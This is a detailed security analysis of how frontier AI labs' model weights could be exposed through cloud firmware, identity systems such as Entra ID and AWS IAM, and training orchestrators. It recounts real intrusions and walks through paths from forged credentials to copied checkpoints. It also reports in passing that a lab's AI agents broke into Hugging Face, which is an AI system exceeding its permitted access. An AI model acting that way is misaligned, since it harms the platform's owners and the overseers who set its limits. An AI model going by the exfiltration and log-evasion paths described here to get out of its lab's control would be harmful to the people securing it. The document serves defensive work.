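A large training run makes it harder to choose between updating every server at once and updating them in stages. If an update takes half an hour, the lab loses only half an hour by installing it everywhere at once, but a bad release could disable the whole cluster. If the provider installs it in ten stages, most servers stay safe, but a job that spans all of them may have to stop ten times. Spare servers help because the provider can update them first and swap them in.

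The provider can often protect servers before it updates them. An attacker can exploit the EDK II flaw only by reaching a server while it starts over the network, so a provider that isolates its start-up network has time to test the fix properly. Supermicro's flaws likewise required administrator rights on the BMC. Isolation is therefore useful even when the manufacturer releases patches quickly, and it is the only defence in the months before a patch exists.

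### Signatures that can survive quantum computers

Most firmware signatures rely on RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large enough quantum computer could break. Supermicro's BMCs, for example, generally use RSA with a 4,096-bit key. An attacker who broke the algorithm could forge firmware signatures without stealing the signing key.

LMS and XMSS, two replacement signature schemes, rely only on hashes. In the simplest version, a manufacturer chooses two secret random numbers, one to stand for 0 and one for 1, and publishes the hash of each. To sign a single bit, it reveals the matching number. Anyone can hash that number and compare the result with the published hash, but a forger would have to reverse a hash. The manufacturer can use each pair only once, because revealing both numbers would let anyone sign either bit.

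LMS and XMSS use a more compact method and combine many one-time keys under a single public key. A 20-level tree of keys allows 2²⁰ signatures, a little over a million. This is ample for firmware, but the manufacturer has to record which keys it has used. If it restores an old backup and reuses a key, an attacker may be able to forge a signature.

ML-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024, needs no such record, but it relies on newer mathematics. Its signatures take up 2.4 to 4.6 kilobytes, compared with half a kilobyte for RSA-4096. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July 2026 researchers used an AI model to weaken HAWK, a different candidate for post-quantum signatures. The attack affected no system in production, but it slightly strengthened the case for hash-based signatures as the cautious choice.

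The chip is the hardest part to change. A manufacturer can build in several key slots and burn a fuse to retire one whose key has leaked. But the code that checks the first signature is usually in read-only memory, so if it supports only RSA, no update can add ML-DSA. The manufacturer can add a loader that uses ML-DSA to check everything after it, but an attacker who can forge RSA signatures could replace the loader. An external chip such as Titan, if it supports ML-DSA, could check the firmware before the old processor reads it. Otherwise the provider has to wait for new hardware.

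Replacing keys across an industry takes years, even when software can change them. Microsoft's 2011 Secure Boot certificates began to expire in June 2026, and Supermicro's *Security Center* was still directing customers to firmware that supports the 2023 replacements.

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). A deadline under the agency's rules falls on 1 January. Firmware signing and hardware roots of trust are among its top priorities, according to *The NSA Urges Faster PQC Migration* (Ishikiriyama, 2026), written for wolfSSL, which sells software for both. NIST's guidance, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), also treats code signing as a separate part of the transition.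 None of this binds a commercial AI cluster, but chip makers that also sell to the government have a reason to comply.

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying "some of the cryptography that protects the internet." The companies said the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and aren't an immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithms and did not mention firmware, so it is unclear from the statement whether firmware signatures are affected.

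Both labs plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, and critical ones sooner, but they can't do the same for read-only code in chips that Amazon or Microsoft owns. A firmware signature matters only while a chip relies on it, unlike encrypted data, which a spy can record now and decrypt years later. Accelerators that labs replace after a few years are less of a concern than older switches and controllers that stay in service.

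### What a lab could ask for

A flaw in one server maker's firmware check affects that company's boards, while a stolen NVIDIA or Trainium signing key could threaten customers across a generation of chips. The danger to the model weights also depends on which component is compromised. Malicious firmware on an accelerator might be able to read them, but on a power controller it might only be able to stop the job.

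The lab is unlikely to detect malicious firmware that carries a genuine signature and the expected hash. Microsoft's planned ledger of approved firmware might expose a version made for one lab, but not malicious code in a release that every customer receives.

A lab with enough bargaining power could ask for a say in when its firmware is updated. The provider might try each release on its other servers first and give the lab a few weeks' notice, except when the release fixes a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. The lab would then benefit from sharing its firmware with other customers, because ordinary faults would appear on their servers first. It would also run firmware with known flaws during those weeks, so it should insist on an isolated management network before asking for the delay.

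## What power does the provider's identity system have over the cluster?

The provider's identity system issues the lab's credentials. A cloud storage service will send a checkpoint to any caller whose credentials pass its checks, so someone who can forge the lab's credentials may not need to touch a server to get the weights. Hostile firmware, by contrast, has to run on the lab's servers before it can reach the weights.

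OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, a 2024 post, describes research systems on Azure that use Entra ID, Microsoft's ordinary identity service for businesses. This is good evidence that OpenAI's research has relied on the same identity service as Azure's other customers, but the post is older than the GB300 cluster and Fairwater, so it doesn't show how those work. The evidence for Anthropic is less direct. AWS says its Identity and Access Management service (IAM) has to authorise every operation in its cloud, so Rainier almost certainly depends on IAM or a separate copy of it.

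### A training program asks for its checkpoint

If a server fails during a training run on Azure, the orchestrator starts the training program on a replacement server. The program has to load the latest checkpoint from storage before it can continue.

The lab had already created an identity for the program in its own identity tenant, much like an employee's account. It had then assigned that identity a role, a named set of permissions such as "read files", and limited the role to the storage that holds the checkpoints.

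1. The program asks for a token at an address that only software on the same server can reach. It doesn't send a password. Azure vouches for the program because Azure runs the server and knows which identity the lab attached to it. OpenAI's *Microsoft Azure*, a guide for customers who connect the two companies' services, explains that programs with a "managed identity" like this don't have to store long-lived secrets.

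2. Entra ID writes a token that names the program, its tenant and the service it wants to use, and signs it with a signing key, much as a manufacturer signs firmware.

3. The program sends the token to the storage service, along with the name of the file.

4. The storage service checks the token and looks up whether the program's role lets it read that file. If so, it decrypts the file and sends it.

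5. Entra ID records that it issued the token. The storage service can record each read too, but customers usually have to switch this on.

The fourth step consists of several separate checks. (The values here are invented.)

| Part of the token | Example | What the storage service should check |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Made with key 7 | Key 7 is current and may sign for business tenants |
| Tenant | The lab | The lab's tenant controls this storage |
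| Subject | Training program 12 | Its role allows it to read this file |
| Audience | Azure storage | The token is for this service and not another |
| Expiry | 18:00 today | That time has not passed |

The storage service normally does all this without checking with Entra ID that it issued the token. This is fast, and it keeps storage working if Entra ID is briefly unreachable. But a forged token with a valid signature works even though Entra ID has no record of issuing it. Most such tokens are also "bearer" tokens, which work for whoever holds them.

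A managed identity doesn't protect a server that an intruder already controls. Someone who took over the host through its BMC could request and receive the same token as the training program.

### AWS signs each request

A lab on AWS also assigns roles, and the AWS Security Token Service gives its programs short-lived credentials. The main difference is that a program never sends storage the secret key it receives. It uses the key to sign each request, and storage accepts the request only if the signature is valid.

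The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts that investigated major security incidents, describes the advantage of signing each request in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). A thief who copies a signed AWS request can only repeat that request, whereas a copied bearer token can be used for anything its owner may do.

AWS also limits what each signing key can do. Leaving out some fixed text, the program computes the key like this:

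signing key = HMAC(HMAC(HMAC(secret key, date), Region), service)

According to Classmethod's *AWS IAM のコントロールプレーンとデータプレーンに思いを馳せてみました #devio2022* (2022), which summarises an AWS keynote, the customer's long-term secret keys stay in the control plane, and each Region (a group of AWS data centres in one area) gets only keys that already have a date and a Region hashed into them. AWS makes these keys with HMAC, a hash that takes a key as one of its inputs. Someone who steals Tuesday's key for storage in Ohio can't work out Wednesday's key, or the key for Oregon, without reversing a hash.

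With this method, a service needs the same key to check an HMAC signature as to make one, so an intruder in one Region's checking system might be able to forge requests in that Region for the rest of the day. A storage server that checks Entra tokens holds only public keys, which can't be used to forge tokens. Microsoft therefore has fewer places where it must guard signing keys, but a thief who gets into one of them gains much more access.

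AWS probably can't avoid central secrets either. Short-lived credentials include a session token, which the Regions have to recognise as genuine. The token service therefore needs a way to make tokens that nobody else can forge, which probably requires a secret. Anyone who stole that secret might be able to create credentials for many customers.

### Regional checks, global permissions

AWS runs one IAM control plane, in Northern Virginia, for all its commercial Regions. Each Region checks requests against its own read-only copy of the roles and policies. If Rainier belongs to the commercial cloud, changing who can read a checkpoint in Indiana means editing a record in Virginia. AWS warns that such a change takes several seconds or longer to reach the Regions. If a lab removes a thief's permission, the thief can keep copying until the change arrives, and at 100 gigabits per second can copy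 another 125 gigabytes in ten seconds.

The token service is more regional. AWS's *Appendix A*, part of a guide to containing failures, explains that the token service doesn't depend on the IAM control plane, so programs can still get credentials if the control plane fails. Until April 2025, every request to the token service's global address went to Northern Virginia. AWS then began to answer these requests in the Region where the customer's program runs, with exceptions such as newer Regions that customers have to enable themselves (AWS, 2025). AWS still sends the logs of these requests to Northern Virginia, so a lab that watches only its own Region's logs could miss them.

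However, AWS says that session tokens from a regional address work in every Region. Dividing the system into Regions therefore contains outages better than it contains theft. A thief who steals a program's credentials in one Region can use them in another, unless the lab has written a policy that forbids it.

Entra ID's main boundary is the tenant. In 2023, one Microsoft key could open email accounts in any of the company's data centres. Microsoft reported in November 2025 that it had since divided many types of keys more finely, but it did not say how many customers share each key.

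Both companies also run separate clouds for some governments and for China. AWS calls these partitions, and AWS's *Partitions* describes each as having its own independent copy of IAM. Credentials from one partition don't work in another.

### Storm-0558 and the 2016 key

In June 2023 the US State Department noticed unusual access to its staff's mailboxes on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. The intruders were a group Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which several sources link to the Chinese government. They were using a genuine Microsoft signing key to make their own tokens. They got into email at 22 organisations and into 503 related personal accounts, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Their victims included the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China.

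Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for its consumer accounts, such as Hotmail. It had automated key replacement for businesses, but staff still replaced the consumer keys by hand. In 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing the consumer keys after a large outage linked to the manual process. It had planned to retire the 2016 key that March, but the key was still valid two years later, and no alarm had alerted the responsible teams to its age.

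A consumer key should have given access only to consumer mailboxes. But customers had asked for one place to look up all of Microsoft's public keys, and Microsoft provided a combined list without properly updating the software that checked tokens against it. Exchange Online confirmed that a key was Microsoft's but not that it was allowed to sign for business tenants, so it accepted tokens for business accounts signed with a consumer key.

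Nobody has established how the intruders got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It soon realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key, and admitted this to the Cyber Safety Review Board in November, but didn't correct its public statement until the following March. Microsoft also suspected a link to a 2021 break-in, when the same group entered its corporate network through an engineer's account. It had no direct evidence of a link, and its logs didn't go back far enough to show when or how the key got out.

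The uncertainty matters more than the correction, because a company that doesn't know how it lost one key can't be sure that it has fixed the weakness or that the intruders took no other keys. The board considered this question unresolved.

Microsoft was confident that the intruders had used the key only on Exchange Online. But the key could also have worked with other applications, from Microsoft and other companies, that accepted consumer accounts or made a similar mistake when checking tokens. There is no public evidence that Azure's storage service was among them.

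The State Department discovered the intrusion because it paid extra for a log of every access to its mailboxes and had written its own alerts using that log. The Commerce Department, another victim, didn't have the licence for this log. Microsoft later turned it on for Commerce but couldn't supply entries from the relevant weeks because it hadn't collected them.

The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, and its strongest evidence was what other providers already did. Google assigns a unique number to as many credentials as it can and records that number in a database when it issues them. A forged credential has no entry in the database, so Google can reject it even if its signature is valid. Oracle requires each customer to have its own key pair. The board recommended that providers replace keys often and automatically, tie tokens to a particular request or connection,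 and limit some keys to a single customer.

### CVE-2025-55241: a genuine token from the wrong tenant

In *One Token to rule them all*, the Dutch security researcher Mollema describes a flaw in Entra ID that an attacker could exploit without a stolen key. He found it in July 2025 while preparing conference talks.

Microsoft's own services sometimes have to act for a user. Exchange, for instance, may have to query a company's directory as the employee who wants the information. Microsoft had an undocumented credential for this, the Actor token, which let one service act as any user of a tenant when it contacted another service.

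One of the services that accepted these tokens was an old interface to the Entra directory. It checked that an Actor token was genuine, but not that the token came from the tenant whose records the caller was requesting. Someone with an ordinary test tenant could therefore have acted as the top administrator of almost any other organisation on Azure's public cloud.

Actor tokens also lacked most of the usual protections. Entra ID didn't log when it issued them. They lasted 24 hours, and nobody could cancel them sooner. They bypassed Conditional Access, the rules customers use to restrict logins, for example to certain devices or places, so customers couldn't have blocked the attack. Reading the directory through the old interface left no trace. An attacker could have looked up a lab's staff, programs, roles and security policies, as well as recovery keys for encrypted laptops if the lab kept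 them there.

Changes to the directory usually left a log entry. The entry would have looked like a real administrator's work, except that it combined the administrator's login name with the name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange. Mollema published a search customers could use to find this mismatch.

Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft had fixed it worldwide by 17 July. In August Microsoft also stopped customers' tenants from obtaining Actor tokens for the old interface. Tom Gallagher of Microsoft's security response team told The Stack that the company had found no evidence of abuse. This is reassuring because Microsoft presumably has better records than its customers do, but customers have little means of confirming the finding.

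Mollema thought an attacker could also have reached Microsoft's own tenant. This was an informed guess, because he tested the individual steps only on tenants he was authorised to access. If he was right, an attacker might have reached a lab's cluster by impersonating the provider's staff, even if the lab's own tenant had been safe.

The missing tenant check probably didn't expose the separate national clouds to tokens from the public cloud. National clouds sign tokens with their own keys, so a public-cloud token would have failed the signature check first. Mollema had no access to a national cloud and couldn't test this, but he suspected that the flaw would have worked between two tenants inside the same one. A separate partition thus protects its customers from outsiders but not from each other, so a partition with only one customer would be the safest.

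### Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. By September 2024 it had moved the signing keys for business and consumer tokens into hardware security modules and automated their replacement. The change covered both the public and US government clouds, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*.

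Microsoft's *Securing our future* reported in April 2025 that the signing service for consumer accounts now ran on confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the rest of the server can't read it. By November, about 95% of the machines that sign Entra tokens had also moved to confidential virtual machines. Microsoft says it had removed 6.3 million old or unused tenants by April and another 560,000 by November.

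The newest figures are from July 2026. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that the company had removed 1.4 million unused applications and isolated 98.7% of the credentials that might let an intruder cross from one tenant or environment to another, up from about 94% in April 2025. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as complete, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress.

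These are substantial changes, but the two flaws were so different that most of the changes address only one of them.

| Change | Effect on the theft and use of the 2016 key | Effect on the Actor-token flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Keys in hardware modules | Would have made theft much harder | None, because the tokens were genuine |
| Automatic replacement of keys | Would have retired the key years earlier | None |
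| Signing on confidential machines | Might have helped, depending on how the key left | None |
| One standard library for checking tokens | Would have helped if the library checked the type of key | Would have helped if the old interface had used it |
| Fewer old tenants and applications | Little | Little, because an attacker could open a new tenant |

Automatic replacement is the surest of these, because it would have worked no matter how the intruders got the key. If Microsoft had replaced the key every month, a copy stolen in 2021 would have been useless in 2023. A hardware module is less certain to work. It stops a thief from copying the key, but an intruder who controls the signing service can still use the module to sign false tokens. Confidential machines make it harder to take over the signing service from the server it runs on, but they don't help if the signing software has a flaw.

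The standard library matters most for the Actor-token flaw. In April 2025, Microsoft was using it to check 90% of the Entra tokens that its own applications received. Mollema found the flaw three months later in an old interface of the kind most likely to be in the other 10%. By November, Microsoft was using the library for more than 94% of these tokens. A high percentage is less reassuring here than elsewhere, because a single service that checks tokens incorrectly can expose every tenant. The library is also a shared layer itself. In 2023, Microsoft's own software kits failed to distinguish consumer keys from business keys, and the mistake spread to the applications that used them.

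Microsoft also reports that it checks many of its most important tokens against a record of the tokens it has issued, as Google does. This check would have exposed the forged tokens in 2023. It would not have caught the misuse of Actor tokens, which Entra ID had issued, unless it also compared tenants. Microsoft has been phasing out the kind of high-privilege access that Actor tokens give, and in November 2025 it reported that this work was 78% complete. Its internal services could still use Actor tokens with the old interface after the August 2025 fix.

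Quantum computers are a longer-term threat to tokens. The Actor token that Mollema published was signed with RSA. Microsoft aims to move its critical products to post-quantum cryptography by 2029, about two years after the date Anthropic and OpenAI have set for their own systems. A lab that meets its deadline may therefore still depend for a while on a provider whose tokens an attacker could forge by breaking RSA. AWS's request signatures rely on hashes, so they should resist quantum attacks better, although other parts of its identity system may not.

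### From a forged administrator to a checkpoint

There is no public sign that either flaw exposed a frontier lab's weights. To judge how close the flaws could have come to doing so, suppose an attacker had used the Actor-token flaw to act as an administrator of a lab's tenant.

The attacker would have controlled the directory, which holds no checkpoints. To reach anything outside it, they would have had to turn the borrowed identity into a lasting one, for example by adding an account, and then sign in to Azure with it. Entra ID would normally have logged the new account.

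Even a real Global Administrator, the most powerful role in an Entra tenant, doesn't automatically have access to the lab's servers and storage, which Azure groups into subscriptions. Microsoft's *Elevate access to manage all Azure subscriptions and management groups* explains that administrators may first have to raise their own access. Microsoft's *Understand when you might need to elevate your access* says that they can then give themselves or anyone else access to every subscription in the organisation. This separation wouldn't stop the attacker, but it could expose them, because administrators at a lab should need to raise their access so rarely that each case justifies an immediate phone call.

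Next, the attacker would have to find the checkpoints, assign their account a role that can read them, and reach the storage service over the network. A careful lab sets its checkpoint storage to reject connections from outside its own private network, even if the caller has a valid token. An administrator can usually change that rule too, but this leaves another log entry. Ordinary encryption adds little protection because the storage service decrypts files for anyone with permission to read them. An encryption key that the lab holds elsewhere could be a much bigger obstacle.

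Finally, the attacker would have to copy several terabytes. They might first copy the files to another account in the same cloud, which a monitor on the lab's own internet connection would not detect. To catch this, the lab would have to notice the reads in the storage log.

A stolen signing key would be worse if Azure's storage service accepted tokens made with it. The thief could then forge a token for the training program, which already has permission to read checkpoints and routinely does. They wouldn't have to add an account, raise their access or assign a role. Only the network rules and a separately held encryption key could stop them. The encryption key would have to be held by a service that doesn't accept Entra tokens, or the thief could forge one for that service too.

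A lab could still detect the forgery by comparing two logs. If Entra ID issued 400 tokens to the training program in a day and the storage service received 401 different ones, somebody forged a token. The comparison works only if both logs identify each token in the same way. Customers' logs didn't allow this in 2023, and the board recommended that providers make it possible.

On AWS, a lab can set an organisation-wide policy that stops everyone in an account, including its administrators, from reading checkpoints unless they use one particular role. IAM checks each request against this policy as well as the account's own rules. An attacker with administrator access to the account would then also need control of the account that manages the organisation, which the lab can keep almost unused.

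OpenAI has added its own access controls on Azure. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* describes AccessManager, a system that gives staff only the access they need and only for a limited time. Changes to infrastructure require approval from more than one person, and unreleased weights have further protections. These controls would hinder an employee who stole a colleague's login. They may not stop someone with a forged Global Administrator identity, who might be able to assign Azure permissions directly instead of requesting them through AccessManager.

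OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes further changes the company made in August, after its own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced permanent privileges, and isolated its riskier workloads so that one compromised program or service could not by itself get unauthorised access to the internet or to other internal networks. These changes were mainly meant to contain OpenAI's models, but they should also slow a human intruder with a forged identity. OpenAI's recent job advertisement for an *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform* mentions a team that builds systems to protect model weights "across multiple cloud environments". A lab that uses several clouds may have copies of its weights behind several providers' identity systems, and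 a thief needs to get past only one.

### Exposure through the identity system

The identity system reaches further than any layer discussed so far. A flaw in how a cloud checks tokens can affect all its customers at once, as well as the provider's own staff accounts. AWS's narrowly scoped signing keys limit the damage from some thefts, but not from an intrusion into the control plane that stores everyone's permissions.

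Although the identity system never handles the weights, compromising it may be the easiest way to get a complete copy of them. An intruder here can also do more lasting damage than in most other layers, because administrator rights might let them delete the checkpoints the lab would need to recover. The lab should therefore keep copies that its ordinary administrators can't delete, preferably under a different identity system. An attacker who can write to storage could also alter checkpoints, so the lab should store a hash of each one elsewhere and check the file against it before loading.

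The lab can log its own role changes and file reads in detail, which gives it far more information than it gets from a management network. But the provider's services produce those logs, and some of the provider's own credentials, such as Actor tokens, left no entry. The board recommended that providers log all access to customers' business data, including their own access, and give customers at least six months of these records at no extra charge.

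The lab controls its roles, its network rules and how many people can administer its tenant, but not the signing keys or the code that checks tokens. A lab with Anthropic's or OpenAI's bargaining power could ask for signing keys that work only for its own tenant, and for checkpoint storage that rejects any token with no record of being issued. Such keys would have limited a theft like the one in 2023 to a single customer, but they wouldn't have stopped the Actor-token flaw unless the storage and directory services also refused tokens signed with any other tenant's key.

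## Who runs the software that schedules and repairs training?

The training program in the checkpoint example got its token because an orchestrator started it on a server with the right identity. Someone who controls the orchestrator can start a different program on that server. That program could request the same token and read the same checkpoint without forging anything.

Whoever runs the orchestrator, much of its repair work has to happen without a person approving it, because large training runs break too often.

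### What an orchestrator does

Kubernetes, which is open source, is the best-documented orchestrator at frontier labs. It runs programs in containers, which package each program with the other software it needs. Each machine in a Kubernetes cluster is called a node.

To start a job, an engineer sends a request to the API server, the part of Kubernetes that receives all instructions. The API server checks that the engineer is allowed to run the job and records it in a database. A scheduler then chooses the nodes. The default Kubernetes scheduler places one container at a time, which suits ordinary web services. A training job that needs 2,000 nodes can't do anything useful with 1,999, so labs often add a scheduler that places the whole group at once. An agent on each chosen node downloads the container, starts it and gives it any secrets it needs, such as a password for a data store.

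While the job runs, other software monitors the nodes. If a node fails, the orchestrator stops sending it work, finds a replacement and restarts the job from its last checkpoint.

The orchestrator doesn't need to hold the weights to schedule and repair training. *Under the hood* (Jeedigunta, Kulkarni and Tripathi) describes an AWS test with 100,000 nodes in which the Kubernetes database grew to 32 gigabytes, far too small to hold a frontier model's weights. But that database normally includes the jobs' secrets. Someone with full control of the API server can also usually start a container with full rights over any node and copy the weights that the node is using.

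### How often training breaks

Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 GPUs stopped more than 400 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours (Aljbab, 2026, *FailBench*). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers on a later job with about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of them, most often the GPUs' memory. At the same rate, Project Rainier's roughly 31,000 servers would cause about 70 interruptions a day, though Trainium servers may be more or less reliable than Meta's.

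In most large jobs, every GPU has to wait when one fails. For 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues give a failure every 18 minutes and a restart time of up to 10 minutes. If each restart took the full 10 minutes, only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, would go to training. They call the 18-minute figure an estimate in one place and production data in another. The rate from the smaller job would give a failure about every 50 minutes, assuming eight GPUs per server. Meta split the job into groups of thousands of GPUs and gave each group its own copy of the model, so that one failure stops only one group. This cut the delay to 3 minutes and raised the useful share to 80%.

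Waiting ten minutes for an engineer to approve a repair could waste almost 17,000 GPU-hours on a cluster of that size, so a lab has strong reasons to let software remove and admit servers without waiting for approval.

Some failures don't require a new server. *Leto* (2026) cites figures from 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, where restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures. In a separate study with 256 GPUs, restarting fixed 73%. The gap is so wide that neither figure helps much to predict how many servers a frontier lab would replace.

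The faulty server can also be hard to identify. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company's system found 38,236 failures with clear symptoms in three months and another 5,948 without them, such as jobs that hung with no error message. Engineers spent more than an hour and a half diagnosing one such hang by hand. When quick tests fail to find the faulty server, the system removes a whole group of suspect machines instead of continuing to search. Training resumes sooner, but healthy servers that have held weights leave the job, and more new ones join it.

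### Three ways to divide the work

In the first arrangement, the lab rents machines and runs the whole orchestrator on them. In 2021, OpenAI described running Kubernetes this way on Azure, with its own API servers and database, in clusters of up to 7,500 nodes for models such as GPT-3. OpenAI's 2024 post about securing its research systems still mentioned Kubernetes, but it is unclear who runs the control plane of the GB300 cluster or Fairwater.

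In the second arrangement, the provider runs the Kubernetes control plane, while the lab runs its jobs on worker nodes in its own account. Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service (EKS) and Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) work this way. So does the managed Kubernetes service from CoreWeave, a cloud that specialises in GPUs, although its workers are physical servers without a hypervisor. CoreWeave also runs software that tests these servers and takes faulty ones out of use.

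Amazon EKS probably manages much of Rainier. AWS's *Amazon EKS enables ultra scale AI/ML workloads* says that Anthropic runs Claude on EKS and has "some of the largest EKS clusters in production", which include both Trainium2 and NVIDIA machines. AWS does not give their size or mention Rainier there, but Rainier's servers would fit in one EKS cluster. AWS's *Amazon EKS now supports up to 100,000 worker nodes per cluster* (July 2025) announced a limit high enough for 1.6 million Trainium chips or 800,000 NVIDIA GPUs. In principle, the 62,500 or so servers that hold a million Trainium2 chips would also fit in one cluster.

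The attraction for Anthropic seems to have been performance. Splitting its work among several clusters had caused problems with networking and resource management. An average of 35% of requests to change something in the cluster had finished within 15 milliseconds, and with the new version of EKS, more than 90% did.

Anthropic does its own scheduling. EKS lets customers bring their own schedulers, and Jeedigunta and colleagues mention that Anthropic's has to fetch very long lists of what is in the cluster. A summary of a talk at AWS's annual conference, *AWS re:Invent 2025*, names one custom scheduler, Cartographer. So Anthropic's software chooses where each job runs but sends those choices to an API server that AWS operates. An intruder with full control of that API server could start containers without going through Cartographer.

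Each EKS cluster has its own Kubernetes control plane, but AWS manages these control planes together. Jeedigunta and colleagues write that services outside the clusters "continually work to secure, scale and update all our clusters". AWS also moved the log behind the Kubernetes database onto an internal system it has been building for more than a decade. These services and the log system are the parts of EKS through which an attack on another customer might reach Anthropic. There is no public information on how much authority they have inside a cluster or whether Anthropic's clusters have their own copies.

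In the third arrangement, the provider runs the training service too. Amazon SageMaker HyperPod supplies the servers, monitors them, replaces faulty ones and can restart the job. It works with either EKS or Slurm, an older scheduler from scientific supercomputing. Slurm runs on a node inside the customer's cluster, but a HyperPod agent writes some of Slurm's settings and overwrites any changes the customer makes to them. The customer can still open a command line on the servers, according to AWS's *Accessing SageMaker HyperPod cluster nodes*. The Amazon team that trains the company's Nova models uses HyperPod with EKS. AWS's description of that setup does not list Anthropic as a HyperPod user.

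### One server leaves and another arrives

HyperPod's documentation is detailed enough to follow a single replacement. (Some of it is from the editions for AWS's European and Chinese clouds, so details may differ in the United States.)

Suppose one of a server's eight GPUs disappears. According to AWS's *Health Monitoring System*, a health agent on the server compares the number of GPUs it detects with the expected number and restarts the server if they differ. If the fault needs more than a restart, the server is labeled for replacement and marked so that it receives no new work. A separate recovery system run by AWS then replaces it.

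The lab can turn this last step off. AWS's *Automatic node recovery* lists two settings, "Automatic" and "None". With "None", the agent still labels faults, but the lab has to act on them. AWS advises against this, which is probably good advice for most customers, but a frontier lab could write software that reads the labels and decides what to do with each server.

A program that restarts a server and reads its hardware logs normally has nearly full control of the operating system. AWS supplies the health agent and runs it on every HyperPod cluster, so a hostile update to the agent might let an intruder run code on servers holding many customers' model weights at once.

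It is harder to tell where the recovery system gets its authority to replace servers. HyperPod creates a role for itself in the customer's account, but AWS limits that role to reading basic details of the EKS cluster and writing logs. The authority must come from somewhere else, probably AWS's own side of the service. If so, the lab can't remove it by editing the role.

People inside the lab may also have more power than they realise. AWS's *Manually quarantine, replace, or reboot a node* explains that when automatic recovery is on, changing a node's health label is enough to have the node replaced. A lab should therefore treat permission to edit labels as permission to remove servers. The damage could be quick, since AWS's repair software replaced 1,000 nodes in under five minutes in a test on EKS.

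AWS warns customers in *BatchReplaceClusterNodes* that replacing a HyperPod server destroys all its storage volumes, so they might lose their work. It doesn't explain how it destroys the data. Nitro servers encrypt their local drives with keys that the hardware discards when the rental ends, which should leave the data unreadable. On hardware without such encryption, the provider has to erase the drives, which may not be possible if a drive is broken. A firmware bug at Meta left some solid-state drives able to read but not write. Such a drive might also be impossible to wipe, and the provider would then have to destroy it.

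A training server usually holds only a slice of the model. If a four-terabyte model is spread over 64 servers, each slice is about 63 gigabytes. A thief who collected drives over several weeks would have slices from different points in training, which wouldn't fit together, whereas slices of a finished model would. An inference server may keep the entire model on its drives to restart quickly, so disposing of it is riskier than disposing of a training server.

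Repairs can destroy traces of an intrusion. AWS's *Troubleshooting Guide* tells customers to collect system logs and the state of the GPUs before they restart or replace a server, because a restart erases some of this information. An automatic repair may leave only minutes to collect it. The lab would do better to copy logs continuously to another system, so that an intruder can't destroy them by making a server look faulty.

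Even then, the lab may be unable to see some records. It receives the health agent's fault reports, but other logs from HyperPod's agents and from server start-up go to an AWS account by default, according to AWS's *SageMaker HyperPod FAQs*. The start-up logs could help a lab that suspects someone has tampered with a new server.

The recovery system supplies a replacement server with the same operating system image and settings as the old one. HyperPod can run deeper tests on the new server before giving it any work. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports on-demand deep health checks* (2026) describes tests that stress the hardware and check its connections while the server is isolated from jobs. A server that passes goes into service automatically.

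These tests look for weak hardware. AWS doesn't mention firmware measurements among them, so a server that performs well would probably pass even if its firmware were malicious. HyperPod can then restart the job from its last checkpoint, which soon puts weights in the new server's memory. At Meta, replacement servers can copy the checkpoint directly from the GPUs of other groups within tens of seconds. Any check on a server's firmware has to happen before it receives the weights.

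A compromised server could damage the weights as well as leak them. Meta's experience with faulty servers suggests that such damage can be hard to trace. Numerical errors interrupted the 32,000-GPU job 37 times, and engineers traced them to seven servers after investigations that took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values. A saboteur would presumably make changes that are harder to notice.

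A lab that runs its own Kubernetes, or has enough control over a managed version, can add its own check before a server is allowed to take jobs. In 2021, new nodes joined OpenAI's clusters with a mark that kept ordinary jobs off them until they passed OpenAI's own tests. Those tests looked for faulty GPUs, but a lab could use the same mechanism to hold a server back until its attestation reports match the expected values.

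Checking the firmware of replacement servers need not slow training. Meta and ByteDance both keep a few spare servers ready, and ByteDance's spares run self-checks before they join a job. A lab could verify the firmware of its spares while they are idle, then request one more firmware report just before using them.

### Exposure in each arrangement

| Question | Lab runs the orchestrator | Provider runs the Kubernetes control plane | Provider runs the training service |
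|---|---|---|---|
| How far could one compromise reach? | The lab's own clusters | Potentially many customers, through the shared management services | Potentially many customers, also through the agents on their servers |
| What power does it give over the weights? | Can stop jobs, and copy or alter weights on the workers | Much the same, if the intruder controls the API server | Much the same, with the provider's agent already on each server |
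| What can the lab see? | Everything the orchestrator records | Requests to the API server, if the lab turns on that log, but not the management services | Reports of faults; some agent and start-up logs go to the provider |
| What can the lab control? | Software versions, access, scheduling and admission | Access, its own scheduler and the workers' software | Access and whether repairs are automatic, but little about the agents |

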